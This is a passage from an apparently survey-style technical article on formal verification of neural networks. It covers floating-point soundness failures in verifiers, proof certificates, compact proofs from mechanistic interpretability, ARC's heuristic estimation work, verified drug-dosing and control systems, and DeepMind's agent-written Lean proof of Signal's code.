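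Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on the first 100 test digits. All ten configurations missed the switch that detects precision and the hardest of the three that detect order. All ten caught the easiest one. Four caught the middle one, which Szász and colleagues attribute to luck. The hardest switch never activated in the eight environments they tried, so the verifiers missed an output that is possible but that nobody has observed.

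### Verifying the code instead

Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, using 912 C programs that each contain a property to prove or disprove. One property concerns the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases in exact arithmetic. In single precision, however, raising the input from 15 to 15.00000286 lowers the output from 0.9375 to 0.93749994. For functions of one variable, they determined whether each property was true by trying every possible 32-bit input.

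In one test, eight general-purpose software verifiers had 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, they gave correct verdicts on 11% of the programs and incorrect verdicts on 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest.

| Type of program | Programs | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 16% |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 16% | 14% |
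| Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant | 108 | 9.8% | 0% |
| Networks that encode logical formulas | 96 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Networks that approximate a polynomial | 96 | 6.6% | 0% |
| Networks that correct errors in a list of signs | 80 | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Controllers trained by trial and error | 296 | 3% | 0% |
| Networks that estimate probability densities | 35 | 0% | 0% |

The last two groups come from the 2022 neural network competition, and their networks have at most a few hundred hidden units. The verifier CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but reported 121 violations that do not exist. ESBMC, which Manino and colleagues help to develop, gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. Its 2025 version gave 231 correct answers and ten wrong ones, and its 2026 version gave 114 correct answers and no wrong ones.

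The translation into C also gives a rough idea of how often rounding matters for networks not built to fool verifiers. Competition tools had found counterexamples to 208 of the translated properties, and for 206 of those, at least one counterexample still violated the property in the C program.

### Tests with known answers

For most competition problems, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a false proof can go unnoticed. *SoundnessBench* (2024) avoids this by training small networks to have counterexamples that standard attacks miss. Kaulen and colleagues explain that every instance in the 2025 version has a counterexample, so an answer of "unsat" probably indicates a bug. The benchmark exposed bugs in NeuralSAT, Marabou 2023 and α,β-CROWN, whose developers proposed the benchmark for the competition.

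SAT ReLU also tests for the opposite mistake. Manino generated 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, and translated them into networks. To exclude inputs strictly between 0 and 1, each network has a second output that sums x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all inputs, and the specification requires this sum to be at most zero. Each term is zero if x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Manino and colleagues report a bug in an earlier published hardness proof, which used a different condition that holds for every x from 0 to 1 and so excludes nothing.

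Ladner and colleagues counted 1,135 answers in the 2026 regular track that were incorrect or lacked a counterexample. Agate produced 955 of them. It is an early tool by a single developer, who blames a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT produced 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each.

These numbers include faulty counterexamples as well as false proofs, so they don't measure how many proofs were false. They also exclude any false "unsat" for which no tool found a counterexample. SobolBox answers "unsat" based on samples alone, yet it has only two errors in the count. The organisers have not yet used the known answers as ground truth, though they plan to explore this.

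### When a counterexample counts

Rounding also makes counterexamples hard to judge. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples whose inputs and outputs broke the specification's limits by a small tolerance. One tool could therefore correctly prove a property while another submitted an accepted counterexample to it.

Since 2026, a counterexample's input has had to satisfy the specification's input constraints exactly. The organisers run the network on that input on a CPU, using a fixed version of ONNX Runtime. Suppose the property is that the output stays below 1. If the run returns 1.00003, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that answered "unsat" loses points. If it returns 0.99995, which misses the bound by less than the tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample gets full points and tools that answered "unsat" keep theirs, so contradictory answers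 can both earn points.

Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. Holding the software fixed makes the verdicts reproducible, but the reference run is still only one of many possible rounded computations. They write that fixed software cannot define validity for borderline cases independently of the implementation.

### Proofs that another program can check

A proof certificate removes the need to trust the verifier. Isac, Barrett and colleagues extended Marabou to produce a certificate whenever it finds that no counterexample exists (*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, 2022). The certificate is a tree with one branch for each case the verifier checked. According to *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), the case at the end of each branch has a list of multipliers that combine the network's equations into a contradiction.

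The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on the interval [−1, 1] shows how this works. Call the two units' outputs a and b and the network's output y, and suppose that y could exceed 1.5. In the case x ≥ 0, the second unit is off, so b = 0, and the remaining equations are

a − x = 0 and a + b − y = 0.

Multiplying the first equation by −1 and the second by 1, then adding them, gives x + b − y = 0. But x is at most 1, b is 0 and y is more than 1.5, so the left side is below −0.5. The certificate for this case is the pair (−1, 1), and the checker needs only multiplication and addition to confirm it. The case x ≤ 0 works the same way.

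On ACAS Xu properties, writing certificates increased Marabou's running time by 5.7% on average, and checking them was usually considerably faster than the original verification. The size of the certificates is a greater obstacle. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) notes that size depends mainly on the number of splits. An ACAS Xu network has about 305 equations, so one list of multipliers takes about 2.4 kilobytes in double precision, and a million cases with one list each would take 2.4 gigabytes. A certificate must also justify the lemmas, which are intermediate results that the verifier used. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives an example with two lemmas and no splits.

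Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, who develop NeuralSAT, have also published a method for generating and checking such proofs. Ladner and colleagues list requiring proofs for "unsat" answers as a long-term goal of the competition.

Anyone who relies on a certificate still has to trust the checker and the program that turned the network file into equations. Checking a certificate can expose bugs and rounding errors in the verifier, but the equations describe the network in exact arithmetic, while the deployed program rounds. A certificate could correctly prove that 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 is 1 while the deployed program outputs 0 because of rounding.

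### A network defined inside a proof assistant

In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) try to eliminate differences between the network that runs and the one in the proof. They define networks in the proof assistant Lean as graphs of basic operations. The same graph can be evaluated with exact numbers, single-precision numbers or intervals. An outside verifier may supply bounds, but Lean checks them against this graph before accepting them.

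Some verification errors have nothing to do with rounding. For example, exporting a network from PyTorch to ONNX may change the padding added around each image. A proof about the exported file can then be correct without applying to the original network.

Users of TorchLean have to trust Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every proof. If they run the network on a GPU, they also have to trust the GPU code, which George and colleagues explicitly leave unverified. TorchLean therefore states its assumption about the order of additions explicitly but does not prove it.

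### What remains to be defined

More engineering could close much of this gap. Developers can fix bugs, publish certificates and write checkers that are themselves proved correct. They can also manage rounding errors by restricting how the network runs. Szász and colleagues point out that interval bounds are practically sound if the order of operations, precision and rounding rules are fixed and the verifier follows them exactly. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting the numbers instead. If all weights and unit outputs are multiples of 1/16, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of 1/256. As long as the computer's error stays below 1/512, rounding to the nearest multiple of 1/256 removes it, whatever the order of operations. Both methods may reduce speed or accuracy.

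A network can give different outputs for the same input if the hardware can vary the order of arithmetic operations. Szász and colleagues therefore define the network's output as the set of all results that can occur with nonzero probability, and require the property to hold for each one. This definition is precise only once someone specifies what the hardware and its libraries may do. ONNX doesn't fix the order of operations, and VNN-LIB 2.0 leaves the meaning of a network to the theory of its file format.

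Existing mathematics may be enough to bound that set. A textbook result limits the error of adding n numbers in any order to about (n − 1)·u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. For 51 numbers between −1 and 1, the error is at most about 0.00015. A verifier could widen its bounds by the error limit at every unit, without searching for the worst order, but the extra width can grow from layer to layer. Some fast convolution methods do more than reorder the additions, so each would need its own error bound. Chip and library makers would have to guarantee these bounds before a proof could rely on them.

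## Proofs about small models that use their internal structure

A proof certificate grows with the number of case splits the verifier has to make, and the verifier makes them without using a description of what the network has learned. Such a description can make the proof much shorter. For example, once we know that Bollig's three-unit network computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, we can prove in one line that it returns the larger input for every pair of numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such descriptions by working out which algorithm a trained network's weights carry out.

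*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed turning descriptions of a network's mechanism into proofs about its performance. A better description should give a shorter proof or a stronger conclusion, so the proof also measures the description's quality. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism, whatever method produced it.

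### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained small transformers to read K whole numbers and return the largest. In the main experiment, K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63. Each transformer has a single layer with one attention head and no ReLUs. The 151 models, trained from different random starting points, answered an average of 99.92% of all sequences correctly.

Each theorem states that a model's average accuracy over all sequences is at least some number b, which doesn't guarantee that accuracy on every sequence. To prove this, people write a general argument that a certain calculation on the weights never returns more than the true accuracy, and a computer then runs that calculation on one model. The argument is short and the same for every model, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

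A brute-force proof runs the model on every sequence. There are 1,000 sequences of three numbers from 0 to 9, but about 16.8 million sequences of four numbers from 0 to 63, and checking those took about 140 trillion operations. Ten such numbers would make about 10¹⁸ sequences. At the other extreme, a proof that the accuracy is at least zero needs no calculation.

In these models, a number's attention score rises by about 1.24 for each increase of 1 in the number. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the score, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it. For the sequence 10, 12, 11, 5, the weights are roughly 6%, 73%, 21% and 0.01%. The head then raises the output score of each number in proportion to its weight, so 12 gets the largest increase. Even three 11s would together get less weight than a single 12. The order of the numbers has little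 effect.

One proof uses the fact that an attention head computes a weighted average. Roughly, if the model is right when every position other than those of the largest and last numbers holds the same number, it is also right when those positions hold a mixture. To cover the sequence 5, 9, 3, 7, for example, it is enough to check sequences made of 9, 7 and 5 and sequences made of 9, 7 and 3. Each case involves at most three different numbers, so there are at most 64³, or 262,144, combinations. Reusing intermediate results reduces the calculation to about 34 million operations, one four-millionth of what brute force requires. The number of operations grows only with the square of the sequence length, K.

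To be even shorter, a proof must avoid listing all these combinations. Such proofs bound parts of the model separately and assume the worst about how the parts combine, which can make the overall bound much too loose. Suppose one part of a score is 10y and another is z − 10y, where y is 0 or 1 and z lies between 0 and 1. The sum is z, so its minimum is 0. The separate minimums are 0, at y = 0, and −10, at y = 1, so adding them gives a bound of −10. Gross and colleagues avoid this by averaging the second part over z, which gives 0.5 − 10y, and moving that average into the first part. The parts become 0.5 and z − 0.5, and their minimums add up to 0, the exact minimum of the sum.

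They tried 102 proof strategies: brute force, the proof with three numbers at a time, and 100 variants of the shorter kind. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Values left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Three numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Two numbers at a time | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
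| Two at a time, without moving the average | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |
| Two at a time, simplified attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |

The last column counts the values someone would still have to measure to describe the model completely, if the structure assumed in the proof is correct. Brute force assumes no structure, so it leaves a score to measure for each of the 64 possible answers on each of the 64⁴ sequences. Proofs that leave fewer values to measure tend to be shorter, but they also prove less.

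The simplified attention scores are based on the assumption that a number's score depends only on its size. This is nearly true of all the models, though some fit it better than others. Among proofs of the same length, models that fit the assumption better had higher bounds. This supports the claim that tightness measures the quality of an explanation, although the evidence comes from one artificial task.

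### Small errors without a pattern

The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. The product is close to one simple pattern, about 600 times as strong as the next. A short proof could therefore simplify each matrix first and skip the multiplication. Each simplification leaves a small remainder, and nobody has described how the remainders combine, so the proof has to assume that they reinforce one another. When Gross and colleagues did this, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the accuracy bound became worthless. Multiplying the matrices shows that the errors stay small, but the short proof was meant to avoid that calculation.

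The worst-case error can be far larger than the typical error. Suppose every entry of four 32 by 32 matrices is an error of size ε, positive or negative at random. Each entry of their product is then a sum of 32³, or 32,768, terms of size ε⁴. If all the terms had the same sign, the sum would have size 32,768ε⁴, but random signs mostly cancel, so its typical size is about 181ε⁴. The worst case is therefore about 181 times the typical one. For ten 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, the ratio is about 3 × 10¹³.

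Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation for why such errors do not build up from layer to layer. If they are right, a short proof about a deep network would usually give a loose bound, even if its author understood everything else about the network.

### A ReLU layer that adds up slices

The transformers above contain no ReLU layers, which are where verifiers have to split cases. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that have one. These networks add two numbers and keep the remainder, as on a clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. Researchers had already explained other parts of such networks, but for the ReLU layer they had run every input and recorded the output. With 100 possible numbers, this takes 10,000 runs, and the resulting description is no smaller than the behaviour it describes.

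Yip and colleagues explain the layer as numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve by adding up thin slices. An identity shows how ReLUs can compute something useful this way when a network represents numbers as angles:

∫ ReLU(cos(θ − φ)) cos φ dφ = (π/2) cos θ, with φ running from 0 to 2π.

If each unit handles one value of φ, the weighted sum of the units approximates the integral and so gives the cosine of θ. A standard error bound for numerical integration then covers every θ, so there is no need to run the model on each input.

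### Using a verifier to test an explanation

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers believe is responsible for some behaviour. They usually test this belief by switching off the rest of the network, for example by setting the other units to zero, and comparing the circuit's outputs with the whole network's on some sample inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace this comparison with a proof. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network with shared inputs. They then use the verifier α,β-CROWN to try to prove that the two sets of outputs never differ by more than a chosen amount for any input within a small distance of the given images. To find a circuit, they start from the whole network, try removing one component at a time, and leave a component out only if this proof still succeeds.

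They ran the search on image networks of the size used in the verification competition. They treated single units as components for digits and convolution filters as components for the other images. For comparison, they ran the same search with samples instead of the verifier.

| Images | Components, by sampling | Of these circuits, robust | Components, by proof | Seconds per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
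| Small photographs | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 |
| Digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 |
| Taxiing aircraft | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 |

Sampling took less than a second per circuit, but most of the circuits found this way failed to match the network in part of the permitted region. The proved circuits match throughout the region and are only slightly larger.

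Removing components one at a time can still leave a circuit larger than it needs to be. Suppose three components compute x₂, x₁ and x₁, and the output is their exclusive-or, which is true when an odd number of them are true. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is x₂. Removing one copy changes the output, but removing both does not. Hadad and colleagues prove that one-at-a-time removal avoids this problem if a matching circuit always still matches after components are added, and they give conditions under which this holds.

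The guarantee covers only small regions around chosen images, and the verifier has to handle the whole network before it can check any part. The method makes explanations of small networks more trustworthy, but it can't extend verification to networks too large for today's verifiers.

An explanation could also be an ordinary computer program. Gross and colleagues mention work by Michaud and co-authors that automatically produces programs from two-dimensional recurrent networks, which are much smaller than the transformers above. Tools for conventional software could then prove that the program meets its specification. That proof would cover the network only if someone also proved, rather than just tested, that the network agrees with the program on every permitted input.

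### Estimates that later arguments can overturn

Gross and colleagues suggest dealing with errors that have no pattern by asking what typically happens instead of what could happen at worst. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their work, had already been studying how to make such reasoning precise. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from an informal habit of mathematicians, who presume that two quantities are independent unless someone gives an argument that they are related.

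Twin primes, which are pairs such as 11 and 13, show how this works. Near a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime with probability 1/(ln n)², which adds up to about 6,250 pairs below one million. But primes above 2 are odd, so if n is prime, n + 2 is also odd and twice as likely to be prime, which raises the estimate to about 12,500. Divisibility by 3 lowers it to about 9,370, because a prime above 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and if the remainder is 1, then n + 2 is divisible by 3. Accounting for divisibility by 5 lowers the estimate to 8,780, and including all larger primes gives 8,250, compared with the true number of 8,169.

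A valid proof remains valid whatever is discovered later, but each of these estimates changed with the next argument. The argument about odd numbers was correct, yet it moved the estimate further from the truth. Someone could therefore mislead others by presenting only the correct arguments that move an estimate in one direction.

Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator as a procedure that takes a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments and returns an estimate. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) discusses what a good one must satisfy:

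- its estimate of a sum equals the sum of its estimates;
- it respects proofs, so if an argument proves that a quantity is positive, the estimate is not negative;
- it cannot predict its own errors, because if its estimates were too low by a known amount, it should already have raised them.

The main open problem in 2022 was whether any estimator accepts the arguments that mathematicians find convincing without also accepting spurious ones.

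### Random networks, estimated without running them

The Alignment Research Center's 2025 *ARC progress update* set a more concrete goal, the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that whenever people can estimate a property of a network by running it on random inputs, some method that reasons from the weights can estimate it at least as accurately with the same amount of computing. The center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives an average-case version, in which the method only has to be as accurate as sampling on average over random networks of a given design.

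Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, reached this goal for some networks with random weights. They estimated the average output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain fully connected network, when its inputs follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve).

The first layer is easy because a weighted sum of independent Gaussian inputs is itself Gaussian. If its standard deviation is σ, the average of its ReLU is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. For the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), this gives an average output of about 0.8 without running the network. After the first layer the values are no longer Gaussian, so the method also uses cumulants, which are numbers that describe a distribution. The first ones are the averages and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure how far the distribution is from Gaussian. The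 method tracks cumulants from layer to layer up to some order K and mostly treats the rest as zero. This step uses the presumption of independence, because cumulants that mix independent quantities are zero.

For a fixed number of layers, the mean squared error shrinks like 1/nᴷ, where n is the number of units per layer. Wu and colleagues prove that when high accuracy is required, the method is faster than sampling by a factor of about n. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLUs. With 256 units per layer, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times for four. With eight hidden layers, they were less efficient than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These figures count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes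 that the method often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised the code for real hardware.

Rare events matter more for safety. Drawing 5,695 samples gives almost no information about an event that happens less than once in 5,695 runs on average. With about the same number of operations, the new method estimated probabilities a hundred times lower than that, with a relative error below 30%. Such an estimate doesn't rule out the event, but it helps assess failures that ordinary tests would probably miss.

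In a trained network, particular higher-order cumulants can become important, and the method would need a way to identify which ones to track. The Alignment Research Center suspects that additional advice, updated at each step of training, could identify them, but no such procedure exists yet. The inputs also need a known mathematical distribution, which photographs and text don't have. How the method handles greater depth is also an open question. AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open* describes a contest the centre launched in 2026 to estimate the average activations of random ReLU networks on a fixed computing budget. According to jamesrahenry's *predicting a network without running*, the networks have 32 layers.

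### A trained network with 432 parameters

Even tiny trained networks can be hard to explain. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks. The recurrent networks in one family take a list of numbers and return the position of the second largest.

The smallest network the centre describes has ten parameters and reads two numbers, so it has to identify the smaller one. In a version with hand-picked weights, the two units hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀) after reading x₀, then ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁) after reading x₁. The output layer takes the difference between the units, giving position 0 a score of x₁ − x₀ and position 1 a score of x₀ − x₁. The smaller number therefore always gets the higher score.

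The trained weights follow this pattern only approximately. In two regions of the input space, two coefficients that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,048. The Alignment Research Center calculated from this difference that the network makes a mistake on about one list in 13,000, which is close to the measured rate. Sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs to show this error rate.

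To judge whether such an explanation is complete, the centre counts the coincidences it relies on, measured in bits. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights accounts for 14 bits, four comparisons between coefficients for 4, and the two near-equalities for about 22, for a total of about 40. An explanation counts as full understanding if its total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights, and 40 bits is plausibly within that limit. Listing every region of a much deeper network would fail the test, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

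A network with 32 parameters takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. The centre considers it more or less understood. The next network it studied closely has 432 parameters, takes ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Some of its 16 units compute running maximums, such as the largest number so far with one position left out. A hand-built network based on such maximums reaches 99%, but it needs 22 units, and nobody has matched most of the trained network's units to it. The analysis relies on five units with few strong connections, but most of the other 11 are more densely connected, and the approximation errors in the explained part are unresolved. The centre wrote that estimating this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does would be a major breakthrough. Hilton (2026) still described the goal as surprisingly difficult in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*,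 a talk given at the end of August 2026.

### Whether short proofs exist

The proofs for four numbers show that at least some trained models have proofs millions of times shorter than brute-force proofs, while giving up less than five percentage points of accuracy. The 432-parameter network doesn't show that other models lack such short proofs, because one may exist that nobody has found.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the executive director of the Alignment Research Center says it is very likely that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, since mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found one eventually. But he gives less than even odds that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour by training. He gives the centre about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and he sees a significant probability that, if the approach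 fails, this will become clear within 6 to 12 months.

The historical argument is weaker than it looks, because mathematicians mostly studied patterns simple enough for a person to notice, and training isn't limited to those. A good explanation also doesn't guarantee a proof. The estimate for the number of twin primes below one million is within 1% of the true count, yet nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs.

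To rule out short proofs, a theorem would have to show that, for the networks training produces on some task, every proof of a useful accuracy bound is about as long as a brute-force proof. The hardness results for verification don't show this, because they concern worst-case networks.

Experiments could provide weaker evidence. Researchers could train networks on the same task with increasingly long inputs, have a program search for the shortest proof of, say, 95% accuracy, and record how the proof's length grows. When the task is to find the largest of K numbers, brute force takes at least 64 times as long with each additional number. If the shortest proofs found grew at a similar rate on many tasks, short proofs would probably be rare. Adding layers instead of inputs would test the speculation about errors without a pattern. If it is right, the accuracy guaranteed by proofs of a fixed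 length should fall further below the network's actual accuracy with each added layer, even for networks whose main algorithm is known.

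## Verified systems with learned parts, and verified ordinary software

A network is usually one component of a larger system, such as a medical device, and the people who depend on that system need a guarantee about all of it. In the systems researchers have verified so far, the learned component is small and the rest is ordinary software and equations. AI agents can now write proofs about ordinary software at a fraction of the former cost, which raises the question of how much they can help verify networks.

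### A network that chooses drug doses

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) verifies a network that sets doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections. Too much damages the kidneys, and too little may leave the infection untreated. Every 12 hours the network takes five inputs (the drug concentration in the blood, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight) and returns a dose. It has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLUs and about 9,000 weights. Its training data came from 50 simulated patients dosed by a simple rule.

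The proof needs a world model, a mathematical description of the environment in which the system acts. Here it is a standard equation for a swallowed drug. After t hours, a dose D adds

C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

to the concentration, where kₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, kₑ is the rate at which it eliminates the drug, and V is the volume through which the drug spreads. Suppose the rates are 1 and 0.1 per hour and the volume is 50 litres. A dose of 1,000 mg then peaks after about 2.6 hours, when it adds 15.5 mg per litre.

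The network must keep the current concentration plus the peak from the new dose at or below the safe limit. If the limit is 20 mg per litre and the blood already contains 8 mg per litre, the dose can be at most about 775 mg. Because the peak is proportional to the dose, this requirement is linear in the network's input and output, so the verifier Marabou can check it for all patients aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kg and whose other readings lie in given ranges. Each check uses fixed values of kₐ, kₑ and V, so a patient with different values needs a new check.

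The proof about the whole treatment, written in the proof assistant Rocq, covers any number of doses. Sirman and colleagues assume that the interval between doses is at least as long as the time to the peak. The contributions of all earlier doses are then already falling when the network chooses a new dose, and the new dose is small enough to keep the total concentration within the limit. The concentration is still within the limit at the next dose, so the same argument applies to every later dose. Tools that follow the set of possible states step by step usually cover only a limited period, because their approximation errors accumulate. The proof about the taxiing aircraft avoided this only because two quantities were enough to describe the aircraft's state.

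Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, state the method in general form. Let N be the network, ψ the requirement it must meet, S the conventional software, W the world model and Φ the safety of the whole system. One then proves

ψ(N), and for every function f, ψ(f) implies Φ(W(S(f))).

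The weights don't appear in the second statement, so only the first has to be proved again after the network is retrained. Daggitt and colleagues used this method to prove the crosswind car safe in four proof assistants, and verified a drug-dosing device in about 1,200 lines of Rocq.

Vehicle connects the two proofs, but the Rocq proof uses Marabou's result as an axiom. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that a bug in Marabou or in the translation could invalidate the proof. Marabou also can't handle the strict inequality that results from negating "at most", so they proved a strict version of the requirement for concentrations up to 99% of the limit. Above that, they proved that the dose is smaller than a tiny amount ε, which they treat as zero. At the limit, any positive dose would violate the original requirement, so a real device would have to round doses below ε down to zero.

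The theorem also leaves out much of the treatment. A network that gave hardly any drug would satisfy it, and Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients. They model a swallowed dose, but hospitals give vancomycin intravenously for severe infections because the gut barely absorbs it. The theorem defines the total concentration as the sum of the doses' contributions, which omits any drug in the blood before treatment, so the model chooses the second dose as if that drug had vanished. Adding a term for the initial amount would fix this without changing the argument, but the omission shows that a machine-checked proof can rely on an inaccurate model of the patient.

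Sirman and colleagues add that, for some systems, no linear property of the network is enough to make them safe. They also expect the time needed for training and proof to discourage companies whose products don't require such guarantees.

### Certificates for controllers

A controller often has to bring a system to a target state as well as keep it within limits. Engineers prove this with a Lyapunov function, which assigns to each state x a number V(x) that falls over time, like the energy of a swinging pendulum with friction. If F(x) is the state one step later, V must be zero at the target and satisfy two inequalities at every other state:

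V(x) > 0 and V(F(x)) < V(x).

Suppose a cart has position p relative to its target and velocity v. In each step, its position changes by v and the controller changes its velocity by −0.5p − 1.5v. Then V = |p + v| + 0.5|v| works. The next position is p + v and the next velocity is −0.5(p + v), so the next value of V is 0.75|p + v|, which is below the current value unless p and v are both zero. The distance from the target can't serve as V because it can increase. A cart with p = 1 and v = 1 moves away to p = 2, while |p + v| + 0.5|v| falls from 2.5 to 1.5.

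Four ReLUs are enough to compute this V. For harder systems, nobody knows a formula for V, so researchers train a network to serve as V and use a verifier to search for a state that violates either inequality. Tools such as FOSSIL add the violations to the training data and retrain the network until the verifier finds none.

A verifier checks the inequalities on a bounded set of states, and the system must not leave that set. Suppose p and v each range from −2 to 2. A cart at p = 1.5 with v = 2 leaves this square in one step. But every state with V at most 1 lies inside the square, and V never rises, so a cart that starts in one of those states stays inside. Near the target, the two sides of the second inequality are almost equal, so even slightly loose bounds can fail to prove it. Verifiers therefore usually exclude a small region around the target, which needs a separate argument.

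If safety is the only concern, a barrier certificate is enough. This is a function that is at most zero at every starting state, is positive at every unsafe state, and can't go from zero or below to positive as the system moves. For the drug device, the concentration minus the limit is such a function. The central difficulty is that networks able to represent more complicated certificates are also harder to verify, a point for which Sirman and colleagues cite a survey by Dawson and co-authors.

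The verification competition's benchmark of such controllers has at most six state variables. Describing a drone's flight takes twelve, for its position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. Dividing each variable's range into ten parts would give a million boxes for six variables and a trillion for twelve.

A longer proof can also start from rules that people already understand. Teuber and co-authors started with collision-avoidance manoeuvres that had been proved safe in the proof assistant KeYmaera X, and derived a requirement for the network from them. Any network that meets the requirement inherits the safety guarantee for unlimited time. Daggitt and colleagues point out that Teuber's group combined the proof about the manoeuvres with the proof about the network by hand, so no program checked that the two fit together.

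### What aviation regulators ask for

Aviation standards for conventional software require developers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it. Nobody can do this for a trained network, because no particular weight implements a requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "learning assurance" for the evidence that replaces this tracing, such as records of how engineers chose the data and checked the trained model.

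In *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (2023), EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace examined what proofs could add to this evidence, using a network that estimates a bearing's remaining life from sensor readings. They looked at properties such as stability and monotonicity, which here means that signs of greater wear don't increase the estimated life. Engineers can specify such properties without defining what a worn bearing looks like in the raw data. However, a network can have both properties and still greatly overestimate the bearing's remaining life.

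EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not systems that act on their own. In November 2025 the agency opened its first regulatory proposal on AI for consultation. These documents set out the evidence an applicant could present, which is a much weaker step than approving a learned flight controller on the basis of a proof.

### Agents prove Signal's code secure

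In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a much larger proof about ordinary software. Agents run by its AlphaProof Code system proved security properties of code that implements the encryption protocol of the messaging app Signal, which WhatsApp and Google Messages also use. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) quotes DeepMind's claim that nobody had previously verified the implementation of such a widely deployed protocol by any method.

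EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) describes the scope of the proof. The agents worked on a small command-line program, linked with Signal's code library libsignal, that sets up a session between two people and exchanges messages. The proof covers the compiled instructions for an Arm processor, so it doesn't rely on the compiler being correct. It excludes key generation and does not cover all of libsignal or the Signal app.

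The specification requires confidentiality and authenticity. It also requires that someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages, and that security returns after a temporary break-in. DeepMind proved these properties against attackers with ordinary computers, assuming that the underlying cryptographic operations are secure. A separate proof, which treats these operations as unbreakable black boxes, shows that the opening exchange stays secret from an attacker with a future quantum computer.

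According to EconoTimes, the agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* attributes about 1.2 million to the protocol's mathematics and 5.3 million to the machine instructions. The web summary of DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives only "over three million". Lean's kernel checks the proofs, so people have to trust only about 26,000 lines, which state the security goals and define what each processor instruction does.

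Human experts reviewed every specification, and the agents flagged about 1% of the codebase for closer human review. As a test, the team put two old bugs back into the code, and the agents proved that each one broke a security theorem. They found no new vulnerabilities in the parts they examined, according to a Wired report quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*.

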